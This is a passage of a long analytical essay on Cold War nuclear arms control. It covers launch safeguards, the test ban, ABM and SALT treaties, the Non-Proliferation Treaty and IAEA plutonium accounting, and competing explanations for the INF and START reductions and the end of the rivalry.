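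A lock can also weaken deterrence. If an attack destroys headquarters before anyone sends the code, the surviving crews cannot retaliate. The US Navy left such locks off its submarine missiles throughout the Cold War because submarines might lose contact with headquarters just when they were needed. It relied instead on procedures that required several officers to act together. Governments have to trade some protection against mistaken launches for more certainty that their weapons will fire when ordered, or the reverse.

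Schelling (1960) had complained that accidental war was still mostly left to novelists, who described how it might begin more explicitly than analysts did. In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a formal agreement on reducing the risk. Each government promised to maintain its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised launches and to tell the other at once about any accident that might cause a nuclear explosion. Each would also report unidentified objects detected by its warning systems if they could lead to nuclear war. Because an unannounced missile test can look like the start of an attack, each agreed to give advance notice of any test that would fly beyond its own territory towards the other.

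The 1971 agreement needed no inspectors because each side had an interest in giving honest warnings. A government that had just lost control of a missile would badly want its enemy to know it was an accident. Schelling expected such self-interest to be more effective than signed agreements. He noted in 1960 that the two sides already kept their patrolling bombers behind certain lines and had stopped nuclear testing without a formal agreement, each presumably expecting the other to resume if it did. But such understandings could be fragile, and the Soviet Union ended the testing pause in 1961.

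### Making a first strike less useful

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left out underground tests after the two sides failed to agree on inspections; Moscow offered three a year and Washington asked for seven (Daley 2026, *Proving the Negative*). Most people valued the treaty because it reduced fallout. Its effect on deterrence was less obvious, because tests could help engineers either protect retaliatory forces or build better weapons for a surprise attack. Schelling had complained in 1960 that there was almost no public discussion of whether further testing would make the balance more or less stable.

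One of Schelling's arguments for a test ban was that it could keep attackers from knowing how reliable their warheads were. An attacker who counts on destroying 91 per cent of 1,000 missile silos, with two warheads aimed at each, needs to know that the warheads are reliable enough. If each warhead succeeds only half the time, a pair destroys 75 per cent, and 250 missiles survive instead of 90. After 1963 neither side could test this by exploding a large warhead above a real silo. The effect was limited, because both sides kept testing underground and improving their warheads.

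The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow in May 1972, limited defences against missiles. According to Gavin, the Soviet side had found the American case for this bizarre, since a weapon that shoots down missiles seems purely protective. The Americans worried that a missile defence could be most useful to a country that struck first, and that its enemy would see the danger. If one side built 1,000 perfect interceptors, each able to stop one warhead, it could stop only half of a first strike of 2,000 warheads. But if it struck first and left its enemy with 900 warheads, it could stop all of them.

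The treaty allowed each side two sites with 100 interceptors each. With 200 interceptors, at least 700 of the 900 warheads would get through. A 1974 protocol cut the limit to one site. Each government had in effect agreed to leave its own people exposed so that the other would not fear losing its ability to retaliate. Daley doubts that AI offers a comparable basis for restraint, because a country that expects a lasting monopoly has less reason to accept vulnerability.

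Gavin questions whether the treaty was necessary. Few American experts expected the Soviet defence, Galosh, to work, and the United States could have let Moscow waste its money or overcome the system cheaply. But even a poor defence can worry planners, who have to allow for the chance that it works. The United States had justified putting several warheads on each missile partly as a way to overwhelm Soviet defences, and those extra warheads made silos vulnerable. Limiting defences removed one justification for adding more warheads.

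At the same meeting, the two leaders signed an interim agreement on offensive weapons. Together, the two documents are usually called SALT I, after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks that produced them. The interim agreement froze the number of land-based launchers for long-range missiles for five years and set ceilings for those on submarines. Both documents also banned interference with the satellites that each side used to count the other's launchers. The interim agreement did not limit warheads. In the earlier example, it would fix the number of silos at 1,000 but let both countries go from one warhead per missile to ten.

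### More warheads during détente

Warhead numbers kept rising throughout détente, the easing of tension between the superpowers that peaked in the early 1970s. Arms control would have seemed to be failing to anyone who judged it by the size of the arsenals. The United States deployed its first missiles with several independently aimed warheads in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed within a few years. By 1980 each had at least twice as many warheads on its long-range forces as in 1970.

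The strategists had never promised smaller arsenals. Schelling wrote in 1960 that it was an open question whether to negotiate for "more arms, less arms, different kinds of arms", or for new rules for existing weapons. *The Future of Arms Control*, a 1961 article, listed the aims as making war less likely, limiting it if it came, and cutting the costs and risks of preparing for it, and it warned that armaments might not fall by every measure. A country that moved its missiles from exposed pads to submarines might have to buy more of them and still make war less likely. Schelling even saw an advantage in weapons that could hit only cities, because they could punish an attacker but not disarm an enemy, though he admitted that this view challenged the disarmament tradition.

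He also doubted that very small arsenals would be safer. If each side has only ten single-warhead missiles and one side secretly builds 20 more, that side can fire 20, destroy about nine of the other's ten, and still have ten left. If each side has 1,000, the same 20 hidden missiles raise the number it can destroy from 455 to about 464. Large arsenals make small violations unimportant, so the two sides can reach agreements without having to find every hidden missile, but a war would destroy far more.

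This argument justifies the submarines but not the new land-based missiles. Adding warheads to accurate missiles in silos created the danger the theory warned against, because an attacker could destroy several missiles with each one it fired. SALT I limited the number of launchers, which was easy to count, but not the number of warheads, which mattered most for crisis stability. The United States then invested in more accurate weapons, including the MX and Trident D-5 missiles. Gavin argues that much of this investment worked against stability and cost far more than the earlier competition in numbers.

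The submarines kept the balance from becoming as dangerous as the table suggests. In 1972 the United States had 41 missile submarines with 16 missiles each. With 20 at sea during an attack, 320 missiles would survive even if every silo and every submarine in port were destroyed. The land-based missiles could still tempt a nervous leader to fire first, but losing them would not have disarmed either country. On this evidence, the case for stable deterrence rests more on each government's own decision to send missiles to sea than on the 1972 limits on offensive weapons.

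### How much the theory explains

Nixon signed the 1972 agreements without accepting the theory behind them. Gavin cites declassified records as evidence that the president wanted nuclear superiority and saw advantages in appearing reckless in a crisis. Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, told a meeting that political conditions, rather than the arms race itself, had caused every crisis in history. If the men who made the agreements did not believe in strategic stability, it is hard to credit the idea with everything that followed, although a treaty can limit interceptors whatever its signatories believe.

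Gavin also rejects the usual account that stability came first and good relations followed. He places the main settlement in 1963, when the United States committed to keeping West Germany from having its own nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union stopped pressing its demands on West Berlin. The United States was still far ahead in nuclear arms. Relations broke down in the later 1970s, after the two sides had reached rough equality. The new Soviet SS-20 missile was mobile and hard to destroy, qualities that American negotiators had called stabilising, yet its deployment against Western Europe helped cause the last major crisis of the Cold War.

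The timing is strong evidence against the claim that mutual vulnerability created détente. It is weaker evidence against the claim that mutual vulnerability made war less likely, since two governments can quarrel bitterly and still have no reason to fire first. The formula q > F / S helps to separate these claims because it assumes that neither side loses anything if peace continues. Jervis notes that early writing on arms control left out what each side expected from continued peace. If leaders expect peace to take away an important ally or their own hold on power, a smaller chance of enemy attack will be enough for them to strike first. The settlement over Germany made peace more attractive to both sides, which placing missiles in silos could not do.

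The strategists also drew on doubtful history, fearing a repeat of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor and of 1914, when they thought military timetables had forced Europe into a war nobody wanted. Gavin replies that most historians now see the First World War as the result of deliberate political decisions, and that American officials knew in 1941 that their demands made war with Japan very likely. But no government in 1914 or 1941 had to decide within ten minutes whether to launch missiles, so those cases cannot show how likely an accidental nuclear war was.

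Schelling's arms control was meant to keep the risk of nuclear escalation low, but he advised making use of that risk during the 1961 crisis over West Berlin. In a paper that Kennedy read that July, he proposed that any use of nuclear weapons there should raise the risk to the Soviet leaders and so force them to bargain, whatever its effect on the battlefield. Paul Nitze, a senior defence official under Kennedy, later objected that if the Americans used three weapons, the Soviets might use six and the Americans would answer with twelve, until one side decided to strike first with everything.

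This contradiction arose from the American promise to defend Western Europe. If each superpower could destroy the other, a Soviet leader might doubt that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Hamburg, and might feel freer to start a smaller war. Theorists call this the stability-instability paradox. Jervis answers that nobody can be sure a small war will stay small, so even a limited American response would carry a frightening risk for Moscow. That risk might deter a Soviet general, but it was less comforting to the West Germans, on whose land a limited war would be fought. To reassure them without letting them build their own bomb, the United States kept plans and weapons for striking first, which somewhat weakened the stability it was negotiating with Moscow.

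## The case for limiting the number of nuclear states

One view of the Cold War is that the danger stayed manageable because so few governments had the bomb. Many more countries seemed able to build one in the 1960s, including West Germany. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, President Kennedy said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He could imagine a president in the 1970s facing as many as 25. In 2026 there are nine, according to the Stockholm arms research institute SIPRI (*Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks*, 2026): the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel.

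Kennedy drew on a secret memorandum that Robert McNamara, his defence secretary, had sent him a month earlier. *Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) reproduces the memorandum's estimates. McNamara thought that eight more countries might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973 and that many others could follow as the cost fell.

| McNamara's eight | Motivation, as he rated it in 1963 | What happened |
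|---|---|---|
| China | High | Tested a bomb in 1964 |
| Israel | Moderate to high | Secretly built a bomb in 1967 |
| India | Low, but depends on China | Tested a device in 1974 |
| South Africa | Not rated | Built six bombs, then dismantled them |
| West Germany | Moderate | No bomb |
| Sweden | Unclear | No bomb |
| Japan | Very low, but depends on China | No bomb |
| Australia | Low | No bomb |

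Of the eight countries, only China and Israel had the bomb by 1973. Pakistan and North Korea, which were not among the eight, built theirs later. Kennedy gave his higher figures as a warning while arguing for a test ban, and he attached the condition "unless we are successful". The gap between his figure of 25 and the actual nine is therefore a poor measure of what later policy achieved.

### Why each new arsenal adds danger

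A world with n nuclear states has n(n − 1)/2 pairs that could fight each other. Four states make 6 pairs, nine make 36, and 25 would make 300. Most pairs have no dispute serious enough to cause a war, but when one country builds a bomb, its enemies have a reason to build their own. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation, which advised President Johnson after China's first test, feared a chain reaction. It expected that if India or Japan built a bomb in response to China's, Pakistan, Israel and Egypt would make similar decisions, and it thought it unrealistic to hope that Germany would then hold back.

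A new arsenal is also small and exposed, which makes it a tempting target. Some of Kennedy's officials considered destroying China's nuclear plants before it had a bomb, and one proposal was to do so jointly with the Soviet Union. Lavoy reports that Moscow rejected the proposal, and the White House turned to diplomacy. The plans for China suggest how dangerous the early years can be, while an enemy could still destroy a new nuclear state's forces. Kenneth Waltz, who thought nuclear weapons made leaders careful, argued in 1981 that their slow spread might make war less likely, but new nuclear states would first have to get through those years.

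Limiting the number of nuclear states did little to limit the two largest arsenals. Carl Robichaud notes in the magazine Asterisk that the superpowers still had 57,000 nuclear weapons between them when the Cold War ended.

### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

Each superpower stood to lose if nuclear weapons spread, even to its allies. Conger (1962), in *Memorandum from Conger to Brubeck, September 27*, passed on a letter by William Foster, the head of the American disarmament agency. Foster was highly confident that the Soviet Union would keep an agreement not to transfer nuclear weapons, because it did not want even its allies to have them. That November, a month after the Cuban missile crisis, Secretary of State Rusk (1962), in *Agreement on Non-Diffusion of Nuclear Weapons*, asked the White House for permission to approach Moscow about such an agreement.

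The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation thought the Soviet Union was increasingly vulnerable to new nuclear states among its neighbours. It predicted that the United States would lose diplomatic and military influence as more countries got the bomb.

West Germany complicated the negotiations. Washington had proposed a nuclear force that NATO members would run together, partly so that the Germans would not want bombs of their own, but Moscow could see the plan as a way of giving them some. The committee wanted to assure the Soviets that nobody could fire the force's weapons without American consent. NATO never created the force. Serious talks began in Geneva in 1965, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968.

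### The bargain, article by article

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, which the UN's disarmament office (UNODA) publishes, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. That covers the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. Any other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state.

- Under Article I, nuclear-weapon states promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, and not to help a non-nuclear state acquire them. They may still help one another with designs.
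- Under Article II, non-nuclear states promise not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them.
- Under Article III, non-nuclear states accept inspection of all their peaceful nuclear material. Every party also promises to export such material, and the equipment for making it, to non-nuclear states only under the same inspection.
- Article IV affirms every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls on those with the technology to share it.
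- Under Article VI, every party promises to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament. There is no deadline.

Article IV lets national governments own enrichment plants and plutonium works as long as inspectors can visit, an arrangement the American consultants of 1946 had thought too dangerous. Asterisk points out that a country can come very close to having a weapon while still obeying the treaty. Under Article X it can then leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

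### How inspectors count plutonium

Safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. OpenAI's founders had this agency in mind in 2023 when they wrote that superintelligence would probably need something similar. Each government declares its material, and plant operators record whatever enters, leaves or changes form. Inspectors then compare the records with what they find. They count fuel assemblies, take samples, and check the seals and cameras they left on earlier visits. For each plant they work out

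material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 500 and ships 480 should end with 120. If inspectors find 117, three kilograms are unaccounted for. They may not have been stolen, because material sticks to pipes and filters and every measurement has some error. But errors can also hide a theft. If a plant handles 800 kilograms a year and can measure it only to within 1 per cent, eight kilograms could disappear without anyone being sure they were missing. According to the IAEA, a cheating government might also install dummy fuel, or borrow material from another plant until the inspectors have gone.

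The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the approximate amount at which it cannot exclude the possibility of a bomb. The figure is eight kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium (at least 20 per cent uranium-235), 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Both figures allow for losses in manufacture, and a bomb can be made with less. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's “Significant Quantity”*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses four kilograms for plutonium. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats a proposal to cut the agency's figures by a factor of about eight, to one kilogram for plutonium. One obstacle to lowering the figures is money, because the agency is already short of funds and Moore calculates that halving the plutonium figure would mean inspecting about twice as often.

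Inspectors also have to find a theft in time for other governments to act. The agency estimates that a government with every other part of a bomb ready would need seven to ten days to turn plutonium metal into finished components. It would need one to three months if it started from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. The planners of 1946 had hoped for a year's warning, but if a country already had a stock of plutonium metal, other governments might have only about a week.

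### What Iraq hid

This kind of accounting starts from what a government chooses to declare, so the accounts for declared material can balance while a hidden plant makes more. The IAEA acknowledges that Iraq had a full safeguards agreement in force while it ran a secret weapons programme, which came to light only in 1991, after the Gulf War. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* reports that some of the work went on at sites the agency was inspecting, in buildings next to those the inspectors visited.

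The IAEA's board began in February 1992 by reaffirming its right to carry out special inspections and asking governments to supply plant designs earlier (Mayhew, 2023). Changes that went beyond the powers it could already claim needed new consent from governments. According to the IAEA, about 70 states negotiated the Additional Protocol, and the board approved its model text in May 1997. The protocol gives inspectors more information and quicker access. If a country has accepted it and inspectors find no sign of hidden work, the agency can conclude that all the country's nuclear material is in peaceful use, not just the material it declared.

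According to Asterisk, 140 states have accepted the protocol. A government that plans to cheat can refuse it, though refusing may arouse suspicion.

### Changing what a bomb is worth

Inspectors cannot make a government stop wanting a bomb, even if they report its programme. In *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, Rostow (1964) told colleagues in Washington to identify the particular factors behind each government's decision and address them directly.

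Suppose a government wants a bomb only because a rival might get one. Let q be the probability that the rival will, L the loss from facing the rival's bomb without one of its own, and c the cost of building one, including any punishment. Building looks worthwhile when

q > c / L

If c is a fifth of L, the government will build once it thinks q, the chance that its rival is arming, is above 20 per cent. If an ally's promise of protection halves L, the threshold rises to 40 per cent. Export controls and sanctions raise c, and inspections can lower q by showing that the rival is not arming.

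The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation recommended reaffirming the American commitment to defend Japan and offering India protection against nuclear attack if it promised not to build a bomb. If Israel built one, it would lose American assurances against being overrun by Egypt. Washington could tell the West Germans that American troops would leave if their country built its own bomb. The committee also wanted to have economic penalties ready that were strong enough to make a government reverse a decision to build one. Because governments want bombs for prestige too, it suggested backing India for a larger role in the United Nations.

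Japan and West Germany stayed under American protection and did not build nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union forbade its allies to have them. But Britain and France built them as members of NATO, and Israel and India built them despite American opposition.

India used supposedly civilian facilities for its 1974 nuclear test, which it called a peaceful explosion. Exporting countries responded with a "trigger list" of items that they would sell only if the buyer accepted safeguards. Some of them formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which set voluntary guidelines for sensitive exports. Asterisk judges that these barriers held up surprisingly well, even against the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, but Pakistan still got its bomb. Force was the last resort, as when Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007.

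### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. American intelligence agencies identified it in 1966 as likely to want the bomb, but thought it would need substantial outside help. In 1973, according to Lavoy, South Africa turned a programme for peaceful nuclear explosions into a crash effort to make weapons. It built six bombs that aircraft could drop before the government ended the programme in 1989 and had them dismantled.

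President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993. He said the threat the bombs were meant to deter had faded because Cuban troops had left Angola and the Cold War had ended. In the formula's terms, q and L had fallen far enough that keeping the weapons was no longer worthwhile. The treaty cannot have been the main cause, since South Africa joined only in 1991. But membership let it show other countries that the bombs were gone, because inspectors could check its account of the uranium it had made.

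### Whether the treaty caused the restraint

Six countries built the bomb between 1945 and 1967, and only four more have done so in the nearly six decades since. The slowdown began around the time of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it would also have happened if the governments that most wanted a bomb had built theirs first.

McNamara's table supports the sceptics. Apart from France, China and three Soviet allies, he assessed 14 countries five years before the treaty existed, and rated ten of them as having low or very low motivation to build a bomb. Of those ten, only India built one. Several governments with weapons programmes, including India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa, declined to sign at first, while Iraq and North Korea joined and cheated. The treaty looks less effective given that most of its members had little wish for a bomb and several of the keenest governments stayed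 out.

Lavoy credits American policy under Johnson with considerably slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. A 1985 intelligence assessment that he quotes gave a different main explanation, that the incentives to build them had "not been as strong as once thought". But it also found that nearly every change in those incentives over the previous decade had increased the disadvantages of building a bomb or reduced the expected gain. That decade began with India's nuclear test and the export controls that followed.

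A government's reluctance to build a bomb could also depend on what other countries did, as McNamara noted of Japan. Egypt signed the treaty in July 1968 in the hope that Israel would follow, but Israel never did. When neighbours both signed, each had less reason to fear that the other would build a bomb. The treaty probably formalised a reluctance that most governments already felt and made it easier to sustain. It had more effect once nuclear exporters backed it with controls.

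### The charge of inequality

India has long objected that the treaty gives five countries a permanent privilege and asks everyone else to renounce it. The cut-off date supports this objection, because India could join only by giving up its weapons, while China, which tested ten years earlier, may keep its own. Non-nuclear states must also open all their peaceful nuclear material to the agency, whereas the five accept safeguards voluntarily on selected facilities and may withdraw material from them, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* describes. Article VI has not produced disarmament, and in May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row.

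Defenders reply that five states already had nuclear weapons in 1968, and that a treaty with the same rules for every state would have had to wait for those five to disarm. In the meantime, a non-nuclear state benefits from its neighbours' promises not to build weapons, whatever the great powers do. This explains why a weaker country might sign, but it does not excuse the five for neglecting their obligation to pursue disarmament. The Committee on Nuclear Proliferation had warned President Johnson that other countries were unlikely to abstain indefinitely if the superpowers continued their arms race. The race continued for another two decades, and most of those countries abstained anyway. In 1995 the parties extended the treaty indefinitely, which would be hard to explain if disarmament by the five were all the others wanted from it.

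## The case for ending the rivalry itself

The Cold War was already over when members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty made it permanent in 1995. One school of thought holds that the nuclear danger really ended between 1985 and 1991, because the United States and the Soviet Union stopped treating each other as enemies. On this view, weapons are dangerous in proportion to their owners' hostility. For example, British submarines have been able to destroy American cities since the late 1960s, but no American president has had to prepare for a British attack.

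Suppose two rivals have a serious crisis once every five years on average, and each crisis has a 5 per cent chance of ending in nuclear war. The annual risk is 0.2 × 0.05, or 1 per cent. Halving both arsenals may hardly change that figure if the remaining weapons can still destroy both countries. But if the rivals settle their quarrel and have a serious crisis only once every fifty years, the annual risk falls to 0.1 per cent, even if neither gives up any weapons. Better relations should also make false alarms less dangerous, because a leader who does not expect an attack has more reason to doubt a radar signal than Soviet leaders had in the autumn of 1983.

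### From the test moratorium to Reykjavik

Mikhail Gorbachev became the Soviet leader in March 1985. He and his advisers believed that nobody could win a nuclear war and that the Soviet Union could not become safer by making the United States feel threatened, ideas they called "new thinking". At first he acted on them alone, stopping Soviet underground nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, the fortieth anniversary of Hiroshima. He extended the halt through 1986 even though President Reagan would not join it (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026, *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms*). In January 1986 he proposed abolishing all nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials dismissed this as propaganda, but documents published by the National Security Archive (2016) show that Reagan welcomed it.

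Reagan and Gorbachev met at Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October 1986. *The Reykjavik File* (Savranskaya and Blanton, 2006) contains records of the summit from both governments. American officials had prepared for modest bargaining over whether to limit ballistic missile warheads to 5,500 or 6,400. Gorbachev instead offered to halve long-range weapons and remove intermediate-range missiles from Europe if both countries stayed in the ABM Treaty for ten years. The Americans proposed eliminating all ballistic missiles over the same ten years, and the two leaders repeatedly discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons.

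The talks broke down over the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan for a partly space-based missile defence. Gorbachev wanted to confine the work to laboratories because he feared SDI would help the United States strike first. American planners had had the same fear about Soviet interceptors before 1972. Reagan compared SDI to keeping gas masks after a ban on chemical weapons, and offered to share the technology. Gorbachev dismissed the offer, saying the Americans would not even share milking machines. Georgy Arbatov, a Soviet adviser, told the American negotiators that their plan required "an exceptional level of trust". Reagan wrote in his diary, which Klein quotes, that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI".

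Gorbachev's own scientists had told him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat such a system cheaply. By 30 October he was ready to allow tests in the air and on the ground, but not in space. Savranskaya and Blanton judge that this came too late. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret American arms sales to Iran, was about to weaken Reagan, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that giving up missiles would mean spending far more on conventional forces. Reykjavik is awkward evidence for the political view because both leaders wanted to abolish nuclear weapons, but their goodwill did not produce an agreement.

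### Fewer missiles and warheads

On 28 February 1987, Moscow announced that it would accept a separate agreement on intermediate-range missiles, without waiting for a settlement over SDI. By July it had agreed in principle to exchange data and admit inspectors, according to a US Department of Defense history. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in Washington that December.

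The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 of them by June 1991, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. Of these, 1,846 were Soviet and 846 were American, according to Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. The American missiles included the Pershing II, which could fly from West Germany to the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes, so removing it gave Soviet leaders more time to judge whether a warning of attack was real.

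In 1963 the two governments could not agree on even a few inspections a year. Now inspectors checked each side's initial count of missiles, watched crews destroy them, confirmed that bases had closed and made visits at short notice. They also kept a permanent watch at the gates of one missile plant in each country. But the treaty did not require either government to destroy the warheads it took off the missiles. According to von Hippel and colleagues, a Reagan administration official explained in 1988 that verifying their destruction would be too intrusive.

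The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed on 31 July 1991 after nine years of talks, limited each country's long-range forces to 6,000 "accountable" warheads on 1,600 missiles and bombers. This was a cut of about a third from the Soviet peak, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed*. The real totals could be higher because a bomber without long-range cruise missiles counted as one warhead however many bombs it carried. The treaty also required the Soviet Union to halve its force of 308 silo-based SS-18 missiles, which could carry ten warheads each. At two warheads per target, the 154 missiles it gave up could have threatened 770 American silos.

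Neither treaty covered tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and are meant for use on a battlefield or at sea. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and the warheads of its short-range land-based missiles, and take tactical nuclear weapons off its surface ships and attack submarines. He challenged Moscow to make similar cuts, and Gorbachev responded with his own on 5 October. According to the National Security Archive, Bush was taking up proposals that Gorbachev had made years earlier.

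This exchange took eight days, whereas START I had taken nine years to negotiate. It was the kind of informal bargain that Schelling had described in 1960. Corin, in *Presidential Nuclear Initiatives*, notes that the pledges were political, not legally binding, and that neither side could verify them. A government that still feared a surprise attack would have had good reason to refuse such terms, so the exchange is some of the best evidence that relations had changed before the pledges were made.

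The American nuclear stockpile fell by half between 1990 and 1994, a larger reduction than in any other period of that length, according to *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991-1992* (Koch, 2018). Declassified US government figures put it at about 23,000 warheads in 1986 and 11,000 in 1996. Outside analysts usually estimate the Soviet arsenal at 40,000 or more in 1986 and Russia's at roughly 25,000 in 1996. The world total therefore fell from a peak of at least 64,000 to fewer than 40,000, including many retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.

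Relations improved faster than the arsenals shrank. By the end of 1990 the Soviet Union had let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall and had accepted a united Germany inside NATO, yet it had tens of thousands of warheads. Advocates of the political view can fairly say that the fear of war faded while nearly all the weapons remained. But there was still a risk that missiles on alert would be launched by mistake.

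### Why Moscow changed course

*The end of the Cold War after 20 years* (Deudney and Ikenberry, 2011) found no overall consensus among scholars on why the rivalry ended, and they disagreed even about which events most needed explaining. If Western pressure ended it, a strong government might be able to end another rivalry the same way, but nobody could plan to repeat an ending that depended on one unusual Soviet leader.

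The political scientist Henry Nau attributes the end of the Cold War to Western pressure, arguing that Reagan's military build-up, the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American economic recovery and Reagan's confidence in Western ideas put the Soviet Union in an untenable position. The INF Treaty fits this account well. In 1981 Reagan proposed that both sides give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Soviet negotiators walked out in November 1983, when new American missiles began to arrive in Europe. Four years later the Soviet Union accepted much the same idea, and it went on to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

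Pressure alone does not explain why the Soviet response changed so much between 1983 and 1987. The Soviet military budget did not increase substantially during the Reagan years, as Anderson argued at a Wilson Center event, and Moscow had a cheap plan for countering SDI. The evidence therefore does not support the popular claim that the Soviet Union bankrupted itself trying to keep up. Aleksandr Yakovlev, one of Gorbachev's closest advisers, was asked whether the American hard line had made Moscow more conciliatory. "It played no role. None," he replied, in an interview quoted by the History News Network. But Yakovlev had helped shape the new policy and had an obvious reason to deny that Washington forced it on him, so his answer cannot settle the matter.

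Other scholars credit Reagan's diplomacy. Beth Fischer, whose book is discussed in the Hoover Institution's *Reagan's Plan*, argues that his administration reversed its Soviet policy in the ten weeks from late October 1983, more than a year before Gorbachev took office. Leffler (2018) thinks Reagan's empathy and willingness to talk to Soviet leaders mattered more than his weapons. This helps explain why Gorbachev found a partner in Washington, but not why a leader like him came to power in the Soviet Union.

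Economic decline gave any Soviet leader a reason to retreat. Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, report that Soviet growth had been slowing since about 1960 and fell by half between 1975 and 1980. In the decade before Gorbachev took office, the American economy grew about one percentage point a year faster. Defence took 15 to 20 per cent of Soviet output in the early 1980s, at least four times the American share. The technological gap was even wider, with the Soviet Union making 51,000 personal computers in 1987 and the United States more than 8.6 million.

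On 4 October 1986, a week before Reykjavik, Gorbachev warned colleagues that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race "because we are already at the limit of our capabilities". Brooks and Wohlforth also find signs of retreat before he came to power. Soviet leaders had privately ruled out invading Poland in 1980–81, and in 1982 Leonid Brezhnev lectured his commanders about controlling military spending.

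A poor government can still choose hostility, as North Korea did when it built a bomb while its economy was collapsing. Decline gave Moscow a reason to spend less, but it did not require Gorbachev to seek the abolition of nuclear weapons or let Eastern Europe go. On the same day as his warning about the arms race, he had told the group preparing for Reykjavik that abolition was his ultimate goal. English (2002) faults Brooks and Wohlforth in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* for neglecting the influence of the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. Brooks and Wohlforth had argued that the new ideas were largely a product of the decline, and that even hard-liners felt its pressure. Valery Boldin, Gorbachev's chief of staff, who later joined a coup against him, acknowledged that the United States had undergone a real technological revolution.

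Some of those ideas came from contacts between Soviet and American scientists. Evgeny Velikhov, a Soviet physicist, became a close adviser to Gorbachev after they travelled to Britain together in December 1984. In May 1986, he and the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed to monitor nuclear test sites in both countries. By July, American seismologists were setting up three stations around the Soviet site at Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan. Their instruments recorded higher frequencies than earthquake researchers normally used, because small explosions are easier to tell from earthquakes at those frequencies. Norwegian recordings from 1979 had shown a distant earthquake clearly at lower frequencies and a half-kiloton Soviet test clearly at higher ones.

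Velikhov also took members of Congress to an unfinished Siberian radar that Washington said violated the ABM Treaty. The visitors concluded that it was built for early warning, not to direct a missile defence. Two years later the Soviet foreign minister admitted that the radar broke the treaty, and workers began tearing it down. In July 1989, Soviet physicists in a helicopter 70 metres away detected neutrons from a nuclear warhead aboard the cruiser *Slava*. American negotiators had claimed that nobody could tell nuclear cruise missiles from conventional ones without intrusive inspection.

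These accounts come from von Hippel and colleagues, who took part in the work and may overrate its influence. But the political scientist Evangelista also finds, in *Unarmed Forces*, that networks of scientists and physicians influenced Soviet arms control from the Khrushchev years onwards. The scientists' work helps explain why Moscow accepted inspection and decided not to build its own version of SDI. It explains less about the timing, because Soviet and Western scientists had been meeting since the 1950s and their advice had far more effect once a Soviet leader wanted it.

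The historian Archie Brown gives Gorbachev most of the credit for ending the Cold War. In *The Human Factor*, Brown rejects the view that Western strength left Moscow no alternative, and he told Prospect that Reagan and the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, were far less indispensable than Gorbachev to a negotiated end. Before Reykjavik, members of the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, warned Gorbachev not to use the word "concessions" in the negotiations, which suggests that another of them would have moved more slowly as leader. But the weak economy probably explains why such cautious colleagues chose him and let him continue for six years. Economic decline best explains why Moscow wanted a cheaper foreign policy, though the speed and extent of the change were mostly due to Gorbachev.

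Gorbachev could also retreat more safely because he had nuclear weapons. For forty years Soviet leaders had kept troops in Eastern Europe partly as a barrier against invasion, but nobody was likely to invade a country with thousands of warheads. Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge that this "margin of safety" made the retreat easier for many in Moscow to accept. Craig (2012), in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse*, goes further and argues that no explanation works unless nuclear weapons are central to it. If so, deterrence helped end the rivalry by making it safer for one side to give up.

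### When the Soviet Union broke up

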